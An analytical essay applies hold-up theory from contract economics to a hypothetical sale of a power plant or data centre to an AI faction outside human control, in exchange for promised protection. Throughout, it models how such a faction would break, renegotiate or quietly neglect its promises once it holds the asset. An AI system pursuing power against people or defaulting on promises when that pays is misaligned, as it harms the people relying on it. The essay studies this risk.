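# Selling physical assets to an AI faction for future protection: the hold-up problem

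## Why does selling an asset for later protection invite a broken promise?

The hold-up problem, a standard topic in the economics of contracts, arises when one side of a deal makes a contribution it cannot take back, and the other side uses that fact to force worse terms on it or pay it nothing. Economists developed the idea using examples from ordinary businesses, such as car makers and their suppliers or newspapers and their printers. It also applies to a bargain people might one day face, in which they sell physical infrastructure to an AI system in return for a promise of good treatment later.

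Suppose two AI factions are competing for power. An AI faction is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that pursues its own goals in rivalry with others and is not under human control. People still own assets the factions need, such as a power plant that one faction wants for its data centres. Seizing the plant would take time and machines the faction needs against its rival, and might wreck the turbines, so it offers the owners a trade. If they hand over the plant today, the faction will protect them afterwards by keeping electricity and food moving to their towns, leaving their people alone and holding off the rival faction. No court has authority over the parties, and no police force could enforce a ruling against a faction.

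Economists call this kind of trade a sequential exchange, because one side performs first and must then rely on the other to perform. The faction must spend resources on protection every year, and once it has the plant, it is hard to see what it gets in return. The economics of hold-up gives a fairly exact account of when a purely self-interested faction would default by not providing the protection it promised.

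The bargain is hypothetical, and no published work appears to treat exactly this sale, though some comes close. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned and acquisitive system stronger than the people around it. It places the two sides in "a world of statelessness", since no third party can enforce anything between them. People in the model still have some leverage, because the system cannot steal what they have not yet produced, and they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. That leverage is more useful to people who sell their future work than to people who sell a power plant, which already exists. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also start from strategic competition between people and AI systems with conflicting goals, and argue that existing law is not equipped for it.

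In most practical writing about deals with AI systems, the AI performs first. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, for example, the AI is safe and useful for a fixed term, and people promise to compensate it later. The main worry is then whether the AI can believe that promise. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* accepts that worry but adds that writers on the subject underrate the risks to people of trading with an AI. In the sale of the power plant, the people perform first, so those risks are nearly the whole problem.

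### Hold-up between firms

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the classic statement of the problem. In its simplest example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the fixed cost of buying it is $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the owner bears the fixed cost whatever happens. A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day for it. The first publisher can therefore plead hard times and cut his payment to a little over $3,500. Because the owner has no better offer, the publisher keeps the use of the press while taking almost $2,000 a day from the owner.

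The $2,000 measures what economists call asset specificity, which is how much more an asset is worth inside one relationship than in its next best use. If the second publisher would also pay $5,500, the first could take nothing. If there were no second publisher, the owner's best alternative would be to move the press elsewhere and earn $1,000 a day, so $3,000 a day would be at risk. The owner's risk therefore depends on what the press could earn without this publisher, and hardly at all on what it cost.

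The best-known case in the literature is that of General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 Fisher was about to expand greatly to supply General Motors. Without a contract, General Motors could then have threatened to buy elsewhere and leave Fisher with factories it could not quickly use to supply other customers. General Motors therefore agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. This created the opposite danger, that Fisher could raise its prices because General Motors was committed to buying from it. To prevent this, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, forbade Fisher to charge General Motors more than it charged other car makers for similar bodies, and sent price disputes to compulsory arbitration.

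According to Klein and colleagues, these careful terms broke down within a few years. Demand for cars rose sharply, and buyers moved from open bodies to the closed ones that Fisher made. Fisher produced far more bodies per dollar of capital than anyone had foreseen, so a formula meant to give it a fair return gave it a very large one. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. By 1924 General Motors found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it bought the rest of the company.

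Historians of the firm dispute much of this. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, calls the story "factually incorrect"; Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, denies that hold-up caused the purchase; and Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, find trust between the two firms rather than opportunism. Benjamin Klein, first author of the 1978 paper, accepts in a later encyclopedia-style entry, *Asset specificity and holdups*, that all the new plants of 1922 to 1924 stood beside General Motors' own. He argues that the hold-up occurred in the earlier bargaining, when Fisher resisted the move until General Motors agreed to pay half of the extra capital, while the old price formula stayed in force.

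One of Coase's reasons for doubt, as Klein reports it, is that the need to consider future business usually keeps firms honest. That may well be true of car makers, but people who have sold their only power plant have no future business to offer the faction. So even a reader who sides with Coase on Fisher Body has little reason to expect the faction to keep its promise.

### What the owner of the plant gets to decide

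The owners of the plant couldn't protect themselves with a better contract, partly because nobody can write down in advance everything that might matter. Grossman and Hart (1986) build a theory of the firm on this fact in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. An agreement about a complicated future will be an incomplete contract, one that does not fix what each side must do in every circumstance. In their theory, the owner of the asset decides whatever the contract doesn't cover. They call this power the residual right of control, and they come close to defining ownership by it.

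Their example is again a printer and a publisher who have agreed on a number of copies of a book. The book sells unexpectedly well, and the publisher wants a second printing, which the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether it happens. The two sides will probably strike a new bargain, since both can gain from it, but the printer gets more from it if he owns the press, because he can refuse.

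A contract for protection would have more gaps than a contract for books. It might not say what happens if the rival faction attacks two towns at once and the buyer can defend only one, if fuel runs short in winter and the plant can supply the hospital or the data centre but not both, or if some of the townspeople have been sheltering the rival's agents. Before the sale, the plant's owners could at least decide who gets the electricity, but the sale gives that decision to the faction. The faction might offer to leave the plant's managers alone except in emergencies, but in practice it would decide what counted as an emergency. Grossman and Hart explain that an owner cannot bind itself in this way because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody specified beforehand, so no clause can list the occasions for using them.

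Even a complete contract needs someone to enforce it. A very capable AI might foresee far more than a company's lawyers can, and so write a far more complete contract, but that would not supply an enforcer. Klein and colleagues distinguish two ways of holding a party to a long-term agreement. An outside institution can compel it, or the other side can withdraw future business. With no court above the parties, the owners can only withdraw future business, and a perfect contract would mostly help them recognize exactly when the faction had broken its promise.

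### When the contribution is the asset itself

The sellers of the power plant are in a worse position than the parties in the textbook cases. The printer who installs a press for one publisher still owns the press, and Fisher Body still owned its factories. Each had sunk money into something that was worth less elsewhere, but each could stop supplying, and the worst it had to fear was being pushed down to its next best alternative. The power plant's owners irreversibly give up the plant itself, so after the sale they have no next best alternative.

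In the printing press example, the printer takes in $4,000 a day after running costs, and the publisher can threaten to take $2,000 of it. Suppose the printer had instead handed the press to the publisher, who would pay the running costs, in return for a promise of $4,000 a day. With no court to appeal to, the printer could lose all $4,000. A second publisher who would have paid well for the press no longer helps him, because he doesn't have the press to offer.

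Common ownership, the textbook remedy, also stops working. Klein and colleagues argue that where assets are highly specific, firms will tend to put them under common ownership, as General Motors did with Fisher Body. This removes the conflict because neither side has a separate firm to exploit or fear. Buying the power plant does this for the faction, which no longer has to run its data centres on electricity that other people might cut off. But General Motors bought its shares under a legal system that could make it pay for them. The faction is buying with a promise, and once it owns the plant it no longer depends on the sellers, which was its main reason to keep that promise.

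### Three ways to default

The faction can default openly by taking the plant and never sending the guards, or by withdrawing them after a year. It can also default in ways that don't look like a betrayal.

Forced renegotiation is less blunt. The faction announces that circumstances have changed and that it can protect only half of the towns, or that it will keep protecting all of them if the owners also hand over a chip factory. Hart (2007), in *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, treats hold-up as one side threatening to withhold its cooperation unless the other agrees to new terms. This can happen without anyone having lied, as Klein insists against writers who liken hold-up to fraud. In his view, it requires only a change that the contract did not cover and too little reputation at stake to stop one side from profiting from that change. The owners of the plant could therefore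 find the faction's intentions sincere on the day of the sale and still face new demands two years later.

Gradual neglect is harder to detect than either. The faction keeps the guards at their posts but lets their equipment age, repairs the towns' power lines last, and passes on warnings of an attack a little late. Klein and colleagues give the example of a leased machine that its owner fails to maintain properly, and note that this is costly to prove. In Hart's model, a smooth relationship depends on many small helpful acts, only some of which the parties can eventually describe well enough to bargain over. After a hold-up they supply only what the contract specifies, in a relationship Hart calls "cold but correct", and they lose some of what they could have gained together. Much of what people would want from a protector seems impossible to specify in a contract. A clause can set the megawatts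 due to a hospital, but it would be very hard to write one that set how quickly the faction must notice a threat or how hard it must fight.

### When the faction keeps its word

Suppose the owners deliver something worth v to the faction each year instead of handing everything over at once. After each delivery, the faction decides whether to spend c on protecting them that year. If it does, the owners deliver again the next year, and so on with no fixed end. If it does not, they never deliver again, and from the next year on the faction gets only its fallback, r, the amount it can get each year without their cooperation. The discount factor, δ, is how much one unit received next year is worth to the faction now. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient faction.

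At the moment of decision the faction already has this year's delivery, so default saves it c at once. The cost of default comes later. A faction that keeps its word gets v − c in each following year, and one that defaults gets r, so default costs it v − c − r a year from next year onwards. The present value of that loss is δ(v − c − r)/(1 − δ). The faction keeps its promise while the loss is at least as large as the saving:

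δ(v − c − r)/(1 − δ) ≥ c

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling the term δc, which then appears on each side, leaves

v − r ≥ c/δ

The left-hand side is the faction's dependence on the sellers, measured by how much more it gets each year with their deliveries than without them. The right-hand side is the cost of protection, scaled up a little because the reward for keeping the promise arrives a year later. Klein and colleagues state the same requirement for ordinary firms. The present value of the extra income a trader expects from staying honest must exceed what it could gain by cheating once and losing the business.

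Suppose a delivery is worth 10 a year to the faction, protection costs it 4 a year, and its discount factor is 0.9. Then c/δ is about 4.4, and the faction keeps its promise as long as its fallback is worth no more than about 10 − 4.4 = 5.6 a year. With a fallback of 5, defaulting saves the faction 4 now but loses it 1 a year afterwards, worth 9 today, so it keeps its promise. With a fallback of 5.8, defaulting saves the same 4 but loses only 0.2 a year, worth 1.8 today, so it defaults.

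With a fallback of 5.8 a year, the faction would still gain from keeping the bargain, which earns it 10 − 4 = 6, and the owners would gain too. The bargain fails anyway because the faction receives its delivery before it has to provide protection. The owners would do better to ask for less, since they can count on yearly protection only if its cost to the faction, c, is no more than δ(v − r). With a fallback of 5.8, that ceiling is about 3.8, so the faction would keep a promise of protection costing 3.7 but break one costing 4.

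The condition is even harder to meet if the owners are slow to notice a default, because they cannot respond until they do. If they keep delivering for n years before they find out, the faction saves c each year for n years before it loses anything, and the same algebra gives v − r ≥ c/δⁿ. If the owners notice within one year, the highest fallback at which the promise holds is about 5.6, as before. If they need three years it is about 4.5, and if they need five it is about 3.2. The owners therefore have good reason to ask for kinds of protection they can check, even where other kinds would do them more good.

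The formula also assumes that the arrangement has no fixed end. Klein and colleagues point out that such an arrangement fails if both sides know which period is the last. In the final year the faction has no further deliveries to lose, so it will default. The owners know this and will not deliver that year. The faction then has no reason to keep its promise the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the start. This is a practical problem because a power plant wears out and a contest between factions may well end. Klein and colleagues suggest bringing in a lasting third party, such as an escrow agent, or relying on a reputation that the cheater could otherwise have sold or used elsewhere. The bargain as described has no such third party.

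### The complete sale

Suppose the owners hand over the whole plant on the first day. The faction then gets the plant's full value every year whether or not it protects them. Its fallback now equals v, its dependence on the sellers is zero, and the condition fails for any protection that costs anything. With the same figures as before, default saves the faction 4 this year, and after discounting, the savings in the following years are worth 3.6, 3.24, and so on, for a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. The faction loses nothing by defaulting, because the sellers have nothing left to withhold.

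A patient buyer and a high price usually reassure a seller, but neither helps here. Patience helps the owners when deliveries come every year, because a patient faction cares more about the deliveries it would lose. After a complete sale, patience increases the faction's gain from default. At a discount factor of 0.95, default saves it 80 instead of 40. A seller who doubts a customer will often ask for more money to cover the risk, but these owners are paid in promised protection, so asking for more increases what the faction saves by breaking its promise. If the owners hold out for protection costing 6 a year, default saves 60.

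Owners who foresee this will not sell, or not on these terms. Klein and colleagues likewise expect firms to give up a transaction when keeping the other side honest costs too much. The faction is then worse off too. It may have been willing to pay 4 a year for a plant worth 10, but it loses the chance because it cannot convince anyone that it would keep paying. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to today's terms. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds a version of it in the wider relationship between people and AI systems whose bargaining power grows, and notes that any device for binding the AI must keep working even though the AI may later be able to outthink those enforcing it.

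This argument assumes that the faction decides only by what it stands to gain or lose. It would not apply to a faction that kept promises because that was its character, but the owners would have to know this before they sold.

### Why a sound agreement can fail later

An agreement can satisfy the condition when the parties make it and later stop satisfying it. Klein uses the term "self-enforcing range" for the circumstances in which each side does better by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. In his account, hold-ups happen when unexpected events push the relationship out of that range. Fisher Body's contract worked under the market conditions of 1919 but stopped working when General Motors came to need a different kind of plant.

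The range can be quite narrow. We can see this by starting from the example above with a fallback of 5, where the faction keeps its word, and changing one figure at a time.

| Change | Dependence (v − r) | Needed (c/δ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.44 | Kept |
| Deliveries worth 9.4 instead of 10 | 4.4 | 4.44 | Broken |
| Fallback of 5.6 instead of 5 | 4.4 | 4.44 | Broken |
| Protection costs 4.6 instead of 4 | 5.0 | 5.11 | Broken |
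| Discount factor of 0.79 instead of 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.06 | Broken |

None of these changes is large, and a struggle between AI factions could produce any of them. The fallback may rise because the faction builds its own plants. The discount factor may fall if the faction is losing, because a faction that might not survive the year has less reason to care about next year's deliveries. If its chance of being destroyed within the year rises from zero to one in eight, its effective discount factor drops from 0.9 to just under 0.79. The owners' protector would then be least reliable when it was under the most pressure.

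The cost of protection is probably the most worrying of the four, because it is low while nobody attacks and will rise when the protection is needed. In the example with a fallback of 5, the whole future of the relationship is worth 9 to the faction. If the rival attacks and defending the towns would cost 10 this year before the cost returns to 4, the faction does better to let the towns fall. Even if it had met the cost of 4 on time through many quiet years, the owners would have learned very little about what it would do in this one.

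The owners could widen the range in advance to some extent. Hart observes that petroleum coke contracts often tie the price to an index. In his model, a price that moves with conditions is less likely to reach a point where one side gains by abandoning the contract. The owners of the plant could similarly agree that the faction owes them less in a year of heavy fighting, provided that both sides can observe how heavy the fighting is. Such terms are worth writing even if no court can enforce them. In a note to his entry, Klein says that the purpose of contract terms is often to make an agreement enforce itself in as many circumstances as possible, so that the parties rely less on reputation. Clear terms would also settle in advance which lapses the owners should answer by stopping deliveries.

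But such terms can only widen an existing range. In Hart's model, a fixed price survives within a certain range, whose width equals the gains that a hold-up would destroy by souring the relationship. If souring the relationship destroyed nothing, the range would have no width, and almost any change in conditions would set off a hold-up. A faction that already owns the plant and wants nothing more from its former owners loses nothing when they turn hostile. The owners have to settle the terms while the faction still needs something from them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* similarly argues that a commitment device is most likely to work if people make it while they still have leverage.

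## Can delivery in stages keep the buyer honest?

The owners lose their leverage over the faction once they have nothing left that it wants, so they might do better to deliver the asset in stages. Suppose they own a data centre with 100 units of computing capacity, and each unit is worth 1 to the faction over its working life. They deliver ten units a year for ten years, and after each delivery the faction protects them for a year. If it fails to protect them, they stop delivering. At worst they lose the ten units they have just handed over, instead of the whole data centre.

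This plan fails because both sides know that the tenth delivery is the last. The faction has no reason to provide the protection it promised in return for that delivery, so the owners won't make it, and the same reasoning then rules out each earlier one. Economists call this backward induction. Splitting the assets into smaller deliveries doesn't help by itself, since a hundred deliveries of one unit also end with a last one.

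### A series with no last delivery

One solution is a series of deliveries that never ends. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, study a seller who spends money on something that benefits a buyer. They assume the worst case for the seller, in which the two sides can write no contract about the investment or its benefits and the buyer can enjoy whatever the seller has put in without paying for it. If the seller had to invest everything before the buyer paid, the buyer would keep its money, so the seller would invest nothing.

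Pitchford and Snyder then let the seller invest a little and wait. The buyer sees the investment and decides whether to pay for it. After each round there is a fixed probability that the relationship breaks down for reasons outside anyone's control, and otherwise they go on to another round. If either side fails to do its part, both stop for good.

In this version neither side ever knows that a round is the last, so backward induction has no final round to start from. The buyer pays because it would otherwise lose the rest of the investment. This threat weakens as the work goes on, because less of the investment is still to come. The seller therefore has to ask for less each time, by making each instalment smaller than the one before.

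In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, a total investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, and the relationship has a one in ten chance of breaking down after each round. The ideal investment is 1, which is worth 2 and so yields a gain of 1. The seller begins by investing 0.20. By their formula, the total rises to 0.32, 0.39, 0.45 and 0.49 over the next four rounds, and approaches 0.81 without reaching it. On average the two sides obtain 90 per cent of the ideal gain, because the early instalments are large and produce most of the gain. With a one in a hundred chance of breakdown, the same formula gives 99 per cent. Pitchford and Snyder prove that the gain approaches the ideal as the chance of breakdown approaches zero, and they expect similar results if the friction is the buyer's impatience instead.

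The seller gains very little from delivery in stages. In the arrangement that Pitchford and Snyder solve for, the buyer repays exactly what each instalment cost the seller and keeps the whole gain. If the buyer had to pay more, it would lose less by walking away. This resembles the earlier finding that the power plant's owners can rely on a promise of protection only if they keep their demands modest.

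### What the buyer will pay for each batch

The data centre's owners have already built it, so they will mostly care about the price they can charge. Suppose for now that the faction pays with something it can hand over immediately, such as fuel. The owners deliver 10 units, then 9, then 8.1, and so on, each batch 0.9 times the size of the last. The total approaches 100 units but never reaches it. Let g be the ratio of each batch to the one before it, and suppose that after each batch the faction owes a fraction f of that batch's value.

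When the faction has just received a batch worth x, refusing to pay saves it fx. If it pays, it can look forward to a batch worth gx, then one worth g²x, and so on, and it keeps a fraction 1 − f of each. The present value of what it keeps is

(1 − f)x(δg + δ²g² + …) = (1 − f)x · δg/(1 − δg)

The faction pays as long as this is at least fx, which simplifies to

f ≤ δg

With a discount factor of 0.99 between batches and g = 0.9, the faction will pay up to 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 per cent, of what each batch is worth to it. If the batches are monthly, a factor of 0.99 comes to about 0.89 over a year, which is close to the 0.9 of the earlier examples. More frequent delivery shortens the wait between batches, so a buyer with ordinary patience behaves like a more patient one.

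The owners can get a better price by letting the batches shrink more slowly, but it takes them much longer to sell the stock. At a discount factor of 0.99 the choice looks like this:

| Size of each batch relative to the last (g) | First batch, as a share of the stock | Highest price, as a share of the batch's value (δg) | Batches needed to deliver 90% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 4 |
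| 0.9 | 10% | 89% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 98% | 230 |

At one batch a month, the slowest of these schedules takes more than nineteen years to deliver 90 per cent of the stock, and the contest between the factions might be over long before then. But the owners have another reason to go slowly, because they can never lose more than the first batch to a single default.

All of this depends on being able to divide the asset as finely as the schedule requires and to arrange each small exchange at no cost. Pitchford and Snyder call costless observation and repayment their crucial assumption. If checking a delivery has even a small fixed cost, the remaining gains eventually fall below that cost and the two sides stop. Both can foresee this, so the last exchange fails, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. Real goods also can't be divided indefinitely. If the 100 units were 100,000 chips,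 the 89th batch would be less than one chip.

Pitchford and Snyder suggest that a little goodwill might be enough to prevent this. If a builder would hammer in the last nail for free, nobody needs a threat to get it done, and even a series of stages with a definite end may be completed. They also point to public construction in the United States, where agencies order work in stages and may stop after any of them. This example supports their case less than it seems to, because those agencies and their builders can also go to court.

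### Paying in protection

The owners in the original bargain want protection, which is harder to buy in stages than anything the faction could pay on delivery. The faction can pay less for a smaller batch, but guarding a town takes about the same resources whether the latest batch contained ten units or one. The town will also still need guarding after the owners have handed over the last unit.

Suppose the owners make the same deliveries of 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, but once a year. Protecting them costs the faction 4 a year, its yearly discount factor is 0.9, and it has no other source of computing capacity. As in the earlier examples, the faction will provide another year of protection only if the next batch is worth at least 4/0.9, or about 4.44. The eighth batch is worth 4.78, but the ninth is worth only 4.30, and later batches are smaller. The faction would therefore stop protecting the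 owners once it had the eighth batch. By then it would have received 57 of the 100 units, and the owners would have had seven years of protection.

Even this assumes that the owners keep delivering. They can work out that the eighth batch will bring them no protection, so they will not deliver it. The faction then has nothing to gain by protecting them after the seventh, and, as before, the same reasoning rules out every earlier delivery, including the first.

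The owners would still have 43 units, which they could use to make the later batches bigger, but that would only use up the stock sooner. The slowest schedule that would give the faction a reason to keep protecting them throughout is 4.44 units a year, and it would exhaust the stock in the twenty-third year. More frequent deliveries would hardly help. However finely the owners divide the stock, 100 units cannot cover more than 25 years of protection at 4 a year, so they cannot secure protection indefinitely.

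The faction would accept this trade if it could bind itself. On the day of the first delivery, the whole series has a present value to it of about 53, and protecting the owners forever would cost it 40. The deal fails because the faction receives its benefits early, but the cost of keeping its promise stays the same every year. That steady cost undermines the series in the same way as the fixed cost that worried Pitchford and Snyder.

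The protection could shrink too. By the formula above, a faction with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would spend up to 81 per cent of the value of each batch. Its yearly spending on protecting the owners would start at 8.1, fall below 4 in the eighth year and reach about 1.1 in the twentieth. That would suit people who expected the danger to pass quickly, but it would be a poor bargain for those who expected to live among stronger AI systems indefinitely.

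The owners might do better to ask for the means of protecting themselves. The faction could pay for each batch with air defences, generators or several years of food, which the owners would keep even if it later defaulted. Payment on delivery would then be possible again, and Pitchford and Snyder's argument would apply. But equipment wears out and needs parts and ammunition, perhaps from the faction, and a faction much stronger than the owners might take back what it had paid.

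A more obvious solution is to sell something that doesn't run out, such as electricity from a plant the owners keep. The arithmetic also assumes that the faction needs each batch as much as the one before, which may be too optimistic if the batches make it more powerful.

### Assets that come in one piece

An owner can hand over a data centre rack by rack, but not a chip factory, because half a factory makes no chips. Pitchford and Snyder accept that investments may be too lumpy to divide efficiently. A factory sold whole is a single batch with nothing after it, so g is zero, and so is δg, the most the faction would pay after delivery. An owner with three factories is only slightly better off, because the series of deliveries still has a definite end.

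The owners might try to hand over most of the factory and keep back a part it cannot run without. The faction would perhaps protect them for a while in the hope of getting that part. But the owners know that protection will stop on the day they deliver it, so they have every reason to keep promising it and never hand it over. The faction knows this too, so it won't believe their promise and won't protect them for long.

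Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, reach a more encouraging result for all-or-nothing investments, though it concerns an earlier stage of the bargain. They consider a party who negotiates with her partner while deciding whether to invest. If the two fail to agree today, she may still invest tomorrow. Her partner therefore expects her to invest eventually. If she has not yet invested, he offers her worse terms, because settling now would save her the expense. This makes holding back less attractive, so she is more likely to invest at once.

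This could matter to owners deciding whether to adapt a factory to one faction's designs, but it depends on the investor being able to refuse to trade after she has invested. In the model, the investment produces its full return only if the two sides agree. Once the owners have given the factory away, the faction can collect the whole return without their agreement.

### Exchange between software agents

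Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they began designing software agents to trade with one another online. Such an agent might be anonymous, and it could vanish after receiving the goods by shutting itself down. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) analyzes when two such agents could complete an exchange that nobody enforced.

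In *eMediator*, a 1999 description of an online marketplace, Sandholm explains their method of dividing an exchange into chunks, which the two sides take turns delivering. A sequence of chunks is "safe" if, at every step, each side expects to gain more from the rest of the exchange than from disappearing with what it has received. Whether a safe sequence exists depends on how the goods divide. The method works best for things that are easy to split up, such as information or computing services. A safe sequence is also much harder to find when the value of one piece depends on which others have arrived, as it would with the parts of a power plant.

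Sandholm's planning program can work with a finite series of deliveries because it factors in how much each side would give up to avoid the reputational damage from cheating. If a buyer would give up 1 to avoid that damage, the seller can arrange the chunks so that the last payment is less than 1, and the buyer will make it even though nothing more is coming. Pitchford and Snyder's builder with his last nail relies on the same idea, since both arrangements shrink the gain from cheating at the last step until a small motive outweighs it.

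Making the last batch smaller does not reduce the final temptation when the owners are paid in protection. When that batch arrives, the faction still owes them every future year of protection. Defaulting then saves it 40, as it did after the complete sale, however small the batch is. In an exchange of goods, a reputation worth 1 would be enough to secure the last payment, but here the faction would need to have a reputation worth at least 40 at stake before the owners could count on its protection.

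Later work found limits to what sequencing can do. In *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, Sandholm and Wang find that whether safe exchange is possible depends on what a party would lose by defecting, what it spends to transfer the goods, and whether a trusted third party is available.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a simulation with language models, gives some idea of how agents behave when they can choose between such arrangements. In one version of its marketplace, agents could sign contracts with a penalty for breach. They completed 2,717 trades over 200 rounds, against 12,563 in the version without special mechanisms, apparently because self-interested agents disliked the risk of the penalty. Of the 3,330 contracts that fell due, agents breached 708, or about one in five. A version with a mediator, which the owners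 of the data centre don't have, did much better, and agents who traded directly while the mediator was available did not cheat at all.

### Starting small

The theory so far assumes the owners know that the faction keeps promises only when doing so benefits it. If they were less sure, they might want to begin with a small delivery and see whether the faction kept its promises. Pitchford and Snyder advise nearly the opposite, which is to begin with the largest instalment.

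*Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) tested starting small in the laboratory. Pairs of strangers played a prisoners' dilemma twice. In this game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Here a player could either take some tokens or give his partner three times as many. The pair had ten tokens to allocate between the two stages. If they put four into the first stage, each could take 4 or give 12 in that stage, then take 6 or give 18 in the second.

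Each session had 22 participants. In two sessions they played 20 of these games, always with a new partner, and in a third they played 40. Before each game, each player proposed a way to divide the stakes, and the computer picked one proposal at random. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in which a computer chose the division.

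Pairs did best when they put roughly a third of the stakes in the first stage and the rest in the second. Many participants learned to start small. In the shorter sessions, the proportion who usually did so rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six, and in the longer session it rose from 45 to 64 per cent. Over the last ten games of the shorter sessions, pairs who chose their own stakes earned about 10 per cent more than pairs whose stakes the computer had drawn. The groups were small and played for modest sums, but the best division was nearly the same in both experiments.

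Starting small works in these experiments because some people like to cooperate when they expect their partner to do the same, and a small first stage lets them find each other while little is at risk. But selfish players also cooperate at first, so that their partner will trust them when more is at stake. The first stage can therefore be too small. Andreoni and colleagues explain that as more of the stakes move to the second stage, early cooperation becomes a weaker sign of what a partner will do later, and the reward for betraying a partner grows.

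The owners of the data centre would face a severe form of the same difficulty. A faction that planned to default after the largest delivery would still protect them for a year in return for a small one. A better test would be a first delivery worth only as much to the faction as the resources it had to spend on the promised protection, but a faction hoping for much larger deliveries could pass that test too.

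Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) reach a related conclusion about contracts in which the seller's costs are hidden and courts offer only limited help. A seller with high costs may be tempted to trade heavily at high prices early on and then break the contract, which they call a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy. The remedy is to increase the volume of trade gradually and delay some payments. If the owners don't know how much it costs a faction to protect them, they have a similar reason to hand over few assets at first.

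The owners could combine the two pieces of advice by making a few small deliveries while they learned about the buyer, then a large one, then a long series of shrinking ones. The small deliveries would screen out a faction too impatient or too short of resources to keep even a small promise. The objection that protection requires the same resources every year would still apply to the shrinking deliveries.

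### Reasoning backwards from the end

Backward induction predicts that a series of exchanges with a known end should collapse at once, but people rarely behave that way. Pitchford and Snyder mention experiments on the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a pot of money and end the game or let the pot grow. In theory, the first player should take the money immediately, but most pairs let it grow for several turns. In prisoners' dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, 10 to 20 per cent of people typically still cooperate in the final one, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

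Experience does not clearly make people defect sooner. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) point out that it did in one earlier experiment, but in another, players began to defect later as they gained experience. If an AI faction were also slow to defect as the last delivery approached, a finite series of deliveries might work better than theory suggests.

Evidence from current language models is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* describes some models that defect near the end of a ten-round game and others that cooperate throughout. The cooperative models cite fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, though they may simply not have applied backward induction. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) examines smaller models, of up to 32 billion parameters, and finds no sign that they reason backwards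 from the final round. Even when the researchers announced that round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount in nearly every setting. The same paper notes that others have reported last-round defection in frontier models, so last-round cooperation may disappear as models become more capable. A faction able to compete for power would presumably be able to reason backwards from the last delivery.

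The owners could try to conceal how many batches they have left, so that the faction can't tell which will be the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played a prisoners' dilemma for fifteen rounds without being told when it would end, and their average rate of cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent throughout. Theory predicts such cooperation from players who think the game will probably continue. If each yearly batch is worth 10 and protection costs 4, a faction with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep providing protection as long as it put the chance of another delivery at 44 per cent or more.

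Secrecy of this kind could prevent the early stages from unravelling, if the owners managed to hide the size of a data centre from a very capable AI. But once the stock ran out, the faction would protect them for only one more year, in the hope of another batch. When none arrived, it would have no further reason to protect them.

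## Is it safer to sell output than the plant that makes it?

The owners of a power plant could keep the plant and sell only its electricity, unlike the owners of a fixed stock of computing capacity. However long the faction had been buying, there would always be another year's electricity left to buy.

The owners can sell the plant outright, lease it, or keep it and sell its electricity. Under a lease, the faction decides how to use the plant for some years while a human crew does the work. Selling output is also an option for the owners of a chip factory, who could sell chips, and for an engineering firm, which could sell components. A supply contract transfers only the rights it lists, such as 300 megawatts at a certain substation. Grossman and Hart call these specific rights. The owners keep the residual rights, which are all those the contract doesn't list.

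### Title, custody and skill

Where there are courts, a lease is much safer than a sale, because a landlord can have a tenant evicted. Without courts, the owners of a leased plant can't enforce their title, so their position depends on who controls the site and who knows how to run it. If the faction can't run the plant alone, it has to keep the old crew and so still depends on people, even after buying the plant. But if it can, a lease is in effect a sale.

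Suppose again that the plant's electricity is worth 10 a year to the faction, protection costs 4, the discount factor is 0.9 and the faction could get 5 a year elsewhere. Under a lease, the faction's machines are already on site. If it defaults, the crew walks out and the faction runs the plant as well as it can. As before, the faction keeps its promise only if its fallback is worth at most about 5.6 a year, so the lease fails if the faction can get more than about 56 per cent of the plant's value without the crew.

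Under a supply contract, the faction would have to capture the plant before it could run it. Suppose it could then get 70 per cent of the plant's full value. It would earn 7 a year from next year, worth 63 today. If it kept its word instead, it would earn 6 a year, worth 54 today, but would have to spend 4 on protection now, leaving 50. The faction therefore gains from capturing the plant only if doing so costs less than 13.

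| Share of the plant's value the faction can get without the crew | Lease | Supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Kept | Kept |
| 70% | Broken | Kept if capture would cost at least 13 |
| 100% | Broken | Kept if capture would cost at least 40 |

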